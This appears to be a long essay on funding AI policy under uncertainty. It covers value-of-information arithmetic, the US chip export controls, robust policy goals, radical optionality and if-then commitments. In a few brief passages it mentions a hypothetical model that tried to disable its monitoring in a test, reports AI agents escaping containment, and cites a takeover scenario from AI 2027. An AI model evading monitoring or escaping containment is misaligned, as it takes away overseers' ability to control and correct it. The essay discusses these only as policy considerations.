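More generally, if p is the initial chance that the goal is good (at least one half) and r is the chance that the study is right, the study is worth (r − p) × 100 units when r is greater than p. The table shows the results for a funder who starts at 60 percent.

| Chance that the study is right | Value of following it | Gain over acting now | Waiting wins if delay costs less than |
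|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 units | 0 units | Never |
| 70% | 30 units | 10 units | 33% |
| 75% | 35 units | 15 units | 43% |
| 90% | 50 units | 30 units | 60% |
| 100% | 60 units | 40 units | 67% |

A study that is right 60 percent of the time is worthless here, because even an unfavourable result would leave the funder at even odds. This somewhat supports Muehlhauser's preference for thorough work. A short paper on a very difficult question may contain real evidence that is still too weak to change anyone's decision.

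How much a delay matters depends heavily on how soon transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a policy does its good or harm evenly over the years until then and has no effect afterwards. Delaying it two years for a study would eliminate 4 percent of its effects if the technology were 50 years away, and 50 percent if it were four years away. A funder who expects the longer timeline should wait and one who expects the shorter timeline should act, even if they agree about everything else. So people who favour acting now may just expect transformative AI sooner than people who want more research.

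The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the possible harm were 300 units, acting now would have an expected value of −60, while following the study would be worth 15, so a funder would never act without the study. Waiting is also more attractive to a funder who could get 25 units by spending the same money elsewhere. That funder wouldn't fund the goal now, but could wait for the study and use the alternative if the result was unfavourable. If the alternative keeps its value in the meantime, waiting is best unless delay reduces the goal's effects by more than about 61 percent.

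Sometimes a funder can learn by acting. If it could tell that a policy was harmful and reverse it after only a fifth of the harm had happened, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52 units, more than the study would be worth even if it caused no delay. This works for a pilot training scheme, but less well for a law that creates its own supporters or a policy that provokes a response a rival won't reverse.

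The same study can also be worth commissioning for people who disagree about the goal. Without the study, a critic who gives the goal only a 40 percent chance of being good would do nothing. Following the study's result would be worth 0.4 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 = 15 units to the critic, the same as the study is worth to the supporter. After a favourable result, the supporter would be 82 percent confident in the goal and the critic 67 percent. After an unfavourable one, they would be at 33 and 18 percent. Their confidence would still differ, but both would act after a favourable result and do nothing after an unfavourable one. However, this requires them to agree on how reliable the study is. If they judge its reliability by whether they like the answer, as seems to have happened with the private research, the study will not help them agree on what to do.

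### Khan's papers on semiconductors

Muehlhauser's best example of research that did give him clarity is a series of papers on the computer chip supply chain by Saif Khan, a lawyer with degrees in physics who was a research fellow at CSET, one of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Muehlhauser said he couldn't tell from the first paper, or even the first five, whether Khan was making real strategic progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated fairly thoroughly most of the key premises and the facts that could undermine the argument. Together the papers made a robust but uncertain case for a particular set of policies.

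Khan's earliest publication on CSET's *Saif Khan* page is a December 2019 memo on China's access to key chipmaking equipment. The series culminated in two reports in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* examined each part of the industry to find where the United States and its allies had the most leverage, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* recommended how to use that leverage.

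The argument was that China imported most of the chips it used and could not yet make the most advanced ones. Its best factories were about six years behind the leaders. The Chinese government was spending about $15 billion a year to catch up, but only 8 percent of an initial round of subsidies had gone to equipment and materials. China would therefore probably keep relying on the United States and a few allies for the machines that print circuits onto silicon and for some specialised materials and software, because no other countries made them.

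Khan recommended that the allies refuse almost all licences to export this equipment. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, which would give the allies some control over how the chips were used. They could block sales for military AI or surveillance while broadly permitting sales for peaceful commercial purposes. He laid out the options as a decision tree, with limits on chip design software as a fallback, and discussed how China might respond. He also warned against acting alone where other countries could supply the same products, and included estimates of what controls would cost the equipment's makers.

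Muehlhauser's description suggests a test for whether research is good enough to act on. Research passes if the researcher has identified the premises the argument needs, studied most of them, and looked seriously for facts that would defeat it, and if the argument still supports a particular set of policies despite some remaining uncertainty. The test doesn't require other experts to agree, and it sets no minimum probability of success.

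This standard is sensible and fits the value-of-information calculation, since further study has little value once the remaining questions are unlikely to change the decision. It also allows for opportunities that may not last. Khan thought the allies' advantage could erode without new policies, so two more years of research might have meant losing some of it.

The test's weakness is that someone still has to decide which defeaters to look for and when the search has been thorough enough. In this case, that person worked for one of CSET's funders. A funder could make the test stricter by listing the premises and defeaters in advance and asking a critic of the policy to add to the list. Muehlhauser also doesn't describe testing whether the policies would lower existential risk, the most important premise for his purposes.

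### What happened to the export controls

The American government adopted a version of this goal on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced export controls to limit China's ability to buy certain high-end chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called this the most expansive export control action in decades.

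It isn't clear how much Khan's papers contributed to the 2022 decision. A year before his final reports, a national commission on AI had already recommended targeted controls on chipmaking equipment, preferably together with the Netherlands and Japan (Abdelhady 2020, *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*). *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose 2022) named Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as an architect of the rules. Khan did later work on semiconductor policy at the White House and advise the Secretary of Commerce, but the profile *Saif Khan* from the Institute for Progress, where he is now a fellow, doesn't date these jobs or connect him with the 2022 decision.

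The government also went further than Khan had proposed, so the argument that satisfied Muehlhauser covered only part of the policy that followed. According to *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022), the rules required a hard-to-get licence for selling advanced chips to anyone in China, which largely cut the country off from the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. Khan had wanted China to keep buying chips for commercial use, because a customer that depends on a supplier has something to lose. Blocking those sales gives China more reason to build its own factories.

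BIS soon had to revise the rules. CSIS (2025) described how Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept selling China slightly slower versions that BIS considered nearly as good for training. The government extended the rules to those chips in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. In 2022 the chip restrictions applied to China and a few other countries under arms embargoes. By 2025 some form of restriction applied to all but 18 countries, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, an advocacy paper that attributes the expansion partly to smuggling.

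The Trump administration then loosened the policy. BIS announced in 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest of the new rules. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council and that specialists were leaving the Commerce Department. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. One condition limited sales to China to half of sales to American customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

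In November 2026 the government tightened the policy again. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the earlier rules hadn't expressly forbidden this. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also requires licences for certain exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

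The new rule may not last either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that President Trump suggested in the same week that Nvidia might be able to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

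### Whether the controls worked

The best evidence that the controls have had an effect is the trouble Chinese companies have taken to get around them. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites a projection from IFP, where Khan now works, that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Companies would have less reason to rent abroad if they could buy equally good chips at home. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* also thought it was very important for China to prevent further controls.

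But the same renting shows how incomplete the controls were, and smugglers got chips into China too. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a 2024 New York Times report on a market in Shenzhen where sellers described deals for hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. Singh also mentions a former OpenAI researcher's unconfirmed claim that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow them to buy. If the claim is true, Chinese developers still depend on American technology, as Khan hoped, but the controls haven't kept it from them.

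CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, is a discouraging precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study, argues that CoCom kept growing, and that its size weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. CoCom also failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The growth of the chip export rules between 2022 and 2025 looks similar.

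China's dependence may also be weakening. Beijing has restricted H200 imports while encouraging companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia has stopped shipping them to China without saying why, but it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in the previous quarter, so demand hadn't disappeared. We can't tell how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency the controls caused, because Beijing was already subsidising the industry heavily before 2022.

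The controls also had costs for the United States. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found significant costs to domestic companies. The paper also predicts that the controls will cripple American makers of chip equipment. China threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule, and it can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the United States imports. Khan had anticipated part of this problem in his 2021 report, which has an appendix on American reliance on Chinese raw materials.

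How well the controls worked depends on what they were for. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that Sullivan wanted "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The controls have probably helped with that by making computing power scarcer and less convenient for Chinese developers. They have done less for Khan's aim of lasting dependence. A funder concerned with existential risk mainly needs to know whether a larger American lead makes catastrophe less likely, and evidence about smuggling, sales and factories can't settle that. People who think the lead gives safety work more time and people who think the controls have made cooperation with China harder can both accept all of this evidence.

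Many of the difficulties since 2022 have involved enforcement, changes of government and rivals' responses. A funder considering a policy that must last a decade should list all three among the things that could undermine it, along with questions about how the technology works.

### How much evidence policy needs

A funder can decide for itself when it has studied a question enough, but governments have to defend their rules to the people who must follow them, and many critics of AI regulation have asked for "evidence-based" policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting too high a standard for it makes governments neglect some risks. Evidence is easiest to find for harms that have already happened and are simple to measure. AI companies also control much of the information about their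 own systems and can choose what to disclose, so evidence of a risk may be missing only because nobody was able to look for it.

They compare this with earlier disputes over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. People who agree about the science may still disagree about waiting, because a company that profits from delay doesn't bear most of the resulting harm. But the early warnings proved correct in both cases, so these examples don't show how often such warnings are false alarms.

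Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They propose 15 measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In terms of the earlier calculation, these would make later studies more reliable. Governments could adopt them before deciding whether to restrict AI development, and meanwhile build the expertise to use what they learn.

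In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on basing policy on scientific evidence and systematic analysis. But they also want policy to speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency about safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith. The two articles therefore recommend many of the same things, and differ more over what to worry about when evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues worry more that governments will use the gap as an excuse to wait, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more that policy will follow hype.

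The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI develops quickly but evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, as American officials did in the 1990s when they set a computing threshold that soon became obsolete. Waiting for strong evidence, however, may leave people exposed to serious harm. The right choice depends on how fast the evidence improves and how much damage is possible in the meantime.

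Rules that produce evidence ease this dilemma more for some questions than for others. Incident reports and independent tests can show what AI systems do and whether particular safeguards fail. They show much less about how China would respond to another round of export controls, or whether careful developers would use a slowdown to make their systems safer. Governments may find out only by trying these policies, and a funder has to decide whether to support such a policy before that evidence exists.

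## Goals that people with opposed views can support

A funder who can't wait for that evidence can look for goals whose value depends less on the disputed questions. Mandatory incident reporting is a common suggestion, because people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up can both use the reports. People often call such goals "robust", but they may mean any of three things.

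A goal is robust in the strict sense if it does more good than harm on every serious view of the disputed questions. Other goals keep later choices open. A government laboratory that tests AI models may find nothing alarming for years, but having one helps officials respond faster and more sensibly if that changes. Still other goals win wide support because people expect different benefits from them.

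A goal can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose some people support a licensing rule because they expect it to slow the leading AI companies, while others support it because they expect it to protect those companies from competitors and so speed them up. The rule has wide support, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do.

The invented figures below give the value of three goals, in units of benefit per $1 million, on three views of AI.

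| Goal | If slower progress is safer | If slowing down helps reckless rivals | If AI is an ordinary technology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on training larger models | 90 | −80 | −40 | −10 |
| Subsidies for faster development | −60 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 15 | 10 | 12 | about 12 |

Incident reporting is the only goal that does good on every view, and it has the highest average for a funder who considers the three views equally likely. But a funder who requires at least 25 units would reject it whichever view is right. A funder who is at least 57 percent confident that slower progress is safer, and splits the rest evenly between the other two views, would expect at least 25 units from the moratorium. So a robust goal may not be worth funding, and a funder with a firm view on the disputed questions has less reason to look for one.

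### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case, and sometimes on a modest rule for similar cases, without agreeing on a general theory of law or morality. Other people may likewise agree that the law should protect endangered species, though some believe we have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep differences make decisions together and treat each other with respect, but he didn't think they guaranteed a correct decision.

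Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, often seemed divided from those concerned with much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that would benefit both, while keeping their separate views, including on which problem mattered more.

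This kind of agreement is much easier to reach than the kind the Forecasting Research Institute looked for, because nobody has to revise a probability. But people still have to mean the same thing by the policy. A consumer advocate might support incident reporting to expose products that hurt people, a safety researcher to get early warning of systems that escape control, and a security official to learn about foreign hackers. All three can vote for the same bill, but they may then disagree about whether a company must report a model that tried to disable its monitoring in a test and harmed nobody. The text of the bill doesn't settle that question unless they have discussed it, which requires going back to their reasons for supporting the bill.

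Support for a goal can also last longer when people have different reasons for it. If evidence showed that foreign hackers weren't much of a threat, the consumer advocate and the safety researcher would still want the reports. A funder should therefore ask supporters what they expect the goal to achieve, and what they would do if they turned out to be wrong.

### What 51 experts endorsed in 2023

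*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported far more agreement in 2023 than Muehlhauser had found two years earlier. Their research centre, GovAI, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The survey defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one of the experts (55.4 percent) replied.

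For 49 of the 50 practices, most of the experts who responded agreed, somewhat or strongly, that companies should adopt them. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with a practice and only 4.6 percent disagreed. Seven practices each had 98 percent support, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, hiring outside auditors, and paying outsiders to attack a model in search of flaws. The most opposed practice was a rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing one, and only 16.2 percent disagreed with it.

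Several features of the survey limit what a funder can do with these numbers. GovAI chose people who knew the subject and were available, and 41 of those it invited didn't reply. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and another three, including Muehlhauser and Karnofsky, worked for or advised Open Philanthropy, which funded GovAI. Miller would want a more varied group before inferring knowledge from a consensus. We also don't know what experts who dislike the whole idea of AGI would have said, since few of them were likely to count as specialists in making it safe.

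People from the AI companies agreed with the practices more than people from universities or civil society did. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was 1.54, compared with 1.16 for universities and 1.36 for civil society. This could mean that the practices are feasible, since the respondents closest to the technology would know if they weren't. It could also mean that the practices, as worded, required little of the companies.

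The wording partly supports the second reading. One statement says that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts can agree with this whether they expect such capabilities next year or not for thirty years. Other statements call for "appropriate" restrictions on powerful models and "adequate" measures against espionage, which experts can support while disagreeing about what is appropriate or adequate. The experts could also endorse all 50 practices at once, but a funder has to know which ones are worth paying for and whether a law requiring them would have the intended effects.

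Still, the experts in the survey agreed a lot about concrete precautions inside a company. Muehlhauser had reported disagreement about larger questions, such as whether faster progress is better, but people who disagree about those can still want a model tested before its release.

Third-party audits and incident reporting, two of the practices with strong support, have since made uneven progress. By April 2026 government institutes in Britain and the United States were testing some models before release, sometimes together, and some leading companies had asked for audit requirements. But LawAI researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock still described a proper auditing regime as a future step, to follow rules on reporting and transparency. Nearly three years earlier, 98 percent of GovAI's respondents had agreed that companies should commission audits.

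Incident reporting has become law in the European Union, but lawyers disagree about what it covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that companies should have to report cybersecurity breaches, as the European Commission has indicated, and warns that relying only on the wording of the Act's definition could defeat its purpose. In the United States, after several AI agents escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient and called for mandatory ones. People who agree that companies should report accidents still have to decide what counts as an accident, who receives the reports, and whether reporting is mandatory.

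### Radical optionality

Expert disagreement usually counts against a policy. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make it one of their premises. They propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well, so that they can respond to whatever kind of AI arrives. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
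2. Nobody can say with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee, to some degree, a technology this powerful that has both civilian and military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do this well will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

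The essay doesn't defend the first assumption, and readers who reject it have little reason to accept the conclusion. The fourth assumption distinguishes the strategy from simply waiting. Suppose transformative AI is five years away and a government needs four years to hire experts, set up secure channels for information and draft workable rules. If it starts now, it will be ready a year early. If it waits two years for clearer evidence, it may understand the problem better, but it won't be ready to act until a year after the AI arrives.

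Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information first. They distinguish transparency rules, which require companies to publish information, from reporting rules, which require companies to give it confidentially to a government office. Publication lets outside researchers check a company's claims, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule for the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

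Whistleblowers are another source of information. California's law specifically protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Winter and Bullock would protect any employee of a leading company who tells the right federal agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal and could have done a lot of damage.

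They also want legislators to leave some definitions to agencies, which can update them faster. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure understates the full development cost because it excludes earlier experiments and equipment. Still, the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to change the threshold.

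Another group of measures would give governments more technical skill. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain's funding is far too low. They suggest higher pay, faster hiring, and a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also favour detailed voluntary standards for securing model weights, with federal contracts as an incentive to meet them. A government can't control how companies use a dangerous model if a foreign state has already copied it.

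The same reasoning makes Winter and Bullock wary of laws that close off choices. In 2025 Congress considered banning the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably have found the ban hard to reverse or replace with federal rules. Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually override some state ones, but want Congress to decide on the federal rules first.

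People who disagree about stopping AI can still see some appeal in this approach. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill disputed the book's case for despair but said the option to slow AI development in the future would be extremely valuable. Someone who opposes a slowdown today can agree with him without conceding much.

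### Whether keeping options open is neutral

Winter and Bullock propose building capacity while avoiding restrictive regulation for now. People with opposed views can support building capacity, but they are less likely to agree on avoiding restrictions, which favors one side of the debate. Someone who thinks the current pace of development is already reckless will see each year without restrictions as added risk, and some of the options they care about, such as stopping before dangerous systems exist, will disappear while governments prepare.

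Winter and Bullock defend waiting on the grounds that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the long-run risk of catastrophe, because research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that a richer society with better AI may be more able to prevent other disasters. Muehlhauser thought these arguments about competition and growth could go either way. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, on the website of Winter and Bullock's own institute, LawAI, argues for slowing down now because nobody knows how to keep the most capable systems reliably under human control. This position conflicts with the advice to hold off on regulation, but it gives no reason to oppose better testing or reporting.

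Winter and Bullock reply to people who want stricter rules that their own measures are more likely to pass, and that nobody has to stop campaigning for a treaty to support them. That is reasonable as long as one campaign doesn't weaken the other. A reporting law could weaken the campaign for a treaty if politicians used it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. It could also help that campaign if the reports revealed dangers that made stricter rules popular. Neither side can cite much evidence about which is more likely with AI.

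The same essay claims that its measures would make AI safer with negligible harm to innovation. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) are less optimistic about policy in general. In *Mapping AI Policy*, an introduction that LawAI also published, they warn that few policies are without drawbacks and that policymakers will face difficult trade-offs. Winter and Bullock acknowledge some drawbacks to their own proposals. Broad whistleblower rules could help employees leave with trade secrets, and letting an agency skip public consultation makes it faster but less accountable. These drawbacks seem small compared with the stakes, but they are not zero.

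They play down the cost too much. In their view, even a policy with a 95 percent chance of being wasted would be worth its price if it had a 5 percent chance of improving the transition at all. This calculation leaves out the chance that the policy does harm, and the good the money could have done elsewhere. Governments can perhaps ignore the second point, because a testing institute costs very little by their standards. A private funder has to consider it, though it would need to pay only for the research and advocacy that persuade a government to act, since taxpayers would pay for the institute itself.

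### Does it suit the industry?

A policy that everyone can accept is suspect partly because the companies it covers can accept it too. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies preserve their autonomy by presenting technical safety tools in a way that draws regulators' attention from legal requirements to voluntary standards, though it doesn't claim that the tools are useless. *Against AI Half Measures*, by two American law professors, makes the broader complaint that legislators who go straight to modest guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

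Both papers are about AI policy in general, and their criticisms fit some of Winter and Bullock's measures better than others. Mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection would reduce companies' control over what outsiders know. Voluntary security standards are closer to what *Anti-Regulatory AI* describes. The advice to hold off on restrictive rules would clearly benefit anyone who would have to obey them.

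In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) endorsed every recommendation and said he had advocated many of them for years. He may support them because he thinks they are wise, because they would cost his company little, or both. Bullock (2026) readily accepts that companies would benefit. He argues that companies may prefer a government that can act competently and precisely if a sudden advance or accident makes the public demand regulation. He and Winter also reject the idea that companies can govern themselves. A group of companies may write better standards than officials could, but it has no legal power over a member that breaks them when billions of dollars are at stake.

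That answer addresses self-regulation but not timing. A company could sincerely want competent regulation in five years and also be glad to have none until then. The most useful evidence will be whether companies still support these measures when a report embarrasses them or an audit delays a product.

### Does it give governments too much power?

Libertarians tend to have the opposite worry, that a government with more staff and information may look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they can't promise it won't, but they reply that reporting rules, testing and better hiring aren't easily abused, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Clark, despite his support, doubted the first claim because a motivated government can often turn an authority into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

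The most serious version of this objection is that a government could use control over AI to entrench itself and punish opponents. Winter and Bullock treat this as a real constraint on their proposals, so they don't recommend expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the American government direct private industry. They discuss a dispute in which, in their view, the Department of War appeared to be misusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency one might want the government to have those powers, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would depend on tests that can distinguish lawful from unlawful orders, and on a government willing to accept the restriction.

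Even an unlikely abuse can matter to a funder. If a goal is worth 40 units, a 1.5 percent chance of a 1,000-unit harm reduces its expected value to 25, the funder's bar. People who hold the same views about AI may therefore disagree about whether testing capacity is robust if they trust the government to different degrees.

One reader of Bullock's article in AI Frontiers wrote that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which has often regulated technology in practice, was no longer politically independent. The reader argued that the commission will struggle to build an expert staff and test new ideas if its members serve at the president's pleasure. Capacity that takes years to build could then disappear after an election, which would weaken the case for building it early.

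Another reader said that all the measures in the article respond only after harm has happened. This is partly wrong, because the full proposal includes testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. But readers in the same group also asked who would decide when to use the new capacity, and Bullock has no full answer. He concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to need regulation. Governments would still have to argue about this, though they would be better informed.

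### Resilience, and the two camps' common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on extinction, reach similar recommendations although they are much less alarmed by AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They advise governments to aim for resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm and recover from it. In their view, non-proliferation, which instead tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on those few never failing.

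They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- Policies that strengthen society in general, such as protecting a free press.
- Policies that make later defences and laws possible, such as transparency rules and technical expertise in government.
- Policies that help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Policies that make sense if AI is a normal technology but could backfire if it isn't, such as encouraging competition through openly released models.

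Narayanan and Kapoor hoped that people with very different beliefs about AI could agree on all but the last group. They still recommended policies in that group, but cautiously and with readiness to change course. The grouping is unusually helpful to a funder because it separates the policies that depend on Narayanan and Kapoor's own view from those that don't. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has released them, so open release also removes an option that Winter and Bullock would want to keep.

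Narayanan and Kapoor have since found common ground with some of their best-known opponents. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In one ending, everyone dies. In late 2025, members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, and that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial. They also agreed that governments must build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and should watch for any company that secretly uses AI to speed up its own research very rapidly.

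This agreement involves far fewer people than GovAI's survey, but in one respect it is better evidence, because the signatories had publicly committed to opposed views and had little to gain by flattering each other. They also seem to want some of the same policies for different reasons. For example, regular reports will help officials fix ordinary failures and stop worrying about exotic ones if AI is a normal technology, and may be the only warning anyone gets if it isn't.

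The statement doesn't cover how fast AI should advance or whether companies should release powerful models openly. The two views differ most on these choices, and one side's preferred policy could be disastrous if the other side is right.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is sceptical of most AI regulation, made a similar but smaller shift. He opposed California's vetoed bill in 2024 but supported the transparency law that succeeded it in 2025, after being impressed by new models that reason step by step. He thinks many measures against catastrophe also make ordinary products more reliable. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he mainly worried that society might lock itself into a worse path while trying to control the technology. Someone with that concern will find transparency rules easier to accept than licences, because a legislature can repeal transparency rules with less disruption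 if they prove pointless.

### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the odds

People who can't agree on how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky described promises of the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or if necessary stops developing it. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't get such help from it.

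Suppose two people are asked to sign a promise to pause development if any model gains a dangerous ability, and a pause would mean losing 100 units of value. A sceptic who sees a 0.1 percent chance that any model will gain the ability expects to lose 0.1 units by signing, while a worried colleague who puts the chance at 25 percent expects to lose 25. Both can sign if they agree that a pause would be worth the loss once a model had the ability. They don't need to agree on the probability, and if no model gains the ability, as the sceptic expects, nobody has to pause.

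They still need to agree on what counts as the dangerous ability, who tests for it, and which safeguards are good enough. The sceptic may also have signed without thinking much about whether a pause was worth 100 units, because the expected cost was close to zero. If a model then approaches the threshold, the expected cost rises a thousandfold for the sceptic and only fourfold for the colleague. A conditional promise can therefore lose supporters as its condition becomes likely, if they signed because they thought it was unlikely.

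Anthropic's safety policy was one of the first major examples. From 2023 the company promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition again raises the question of whether a careful developer lowers the risk by slowing down while its rivals continue. Anthropic promised to pause in 2023 without answering that question, but by 2026 it had evidently decided that the answer depended on its lead over them.

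This is one company's decision about its own policy, so it can't show that every if-then commitment will fail. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and a law that applied to all leading developers wouldn't put a careful developer at the same disadvantage. But a funder who supports conditional commitments should value a promise much less if the company that made it can also judge whether the condition has been met and rewrite the terms. The statement about pausing in GovAI's survey didn't mention competitors, so we don't know how many of the experts would have agreed that a company should pause alone.

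### Whether widely acceptable goals matter enough

Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that there was no consensus even on making government smarter about AI, in some cases because people doubted that it would be decisive. This is a serious challenge to the approach of seeking goals that people with opposed views can support, because most of radical optionality and many of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policies are detailed versions of the same goal.

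The objection is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a good government decision about transformative AI would be worth 1,000 units more than a bad one, and that a grant would raise the chance of a good decision from 50 to 60 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that the government's decision will determine the outcome, the grant is worth

0.4 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 40 units.

A critic who thinks that companies or foreign rivals will almost certainly determine the outcome might put that chance at 5 percent, which makes the grant worth only 5 units. If a grant must be worth at least 25 units to be funded, the supporter would fund this one and the critic wouldn't, even though both think it would do good. To persuade the critic, the supporter would have to show that governments are likely to face a decision that matters, and that better-informed officials would decide it differently. Showing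 that testing and reporting are harmless wouldn't help.

Winter and Bullock's third assumption is that government oversight is inevitable, and the export controls of 2022 make it harder to believe that governments won't intervene. It is more doubtful that expertise will improve what they do, because the later history of those controls includes officials who understood the chips well and a president who changed the policy anyway. If the main obstacle is that politicians don't want to restrict AI, more expertise will improve the outcome only slightly.

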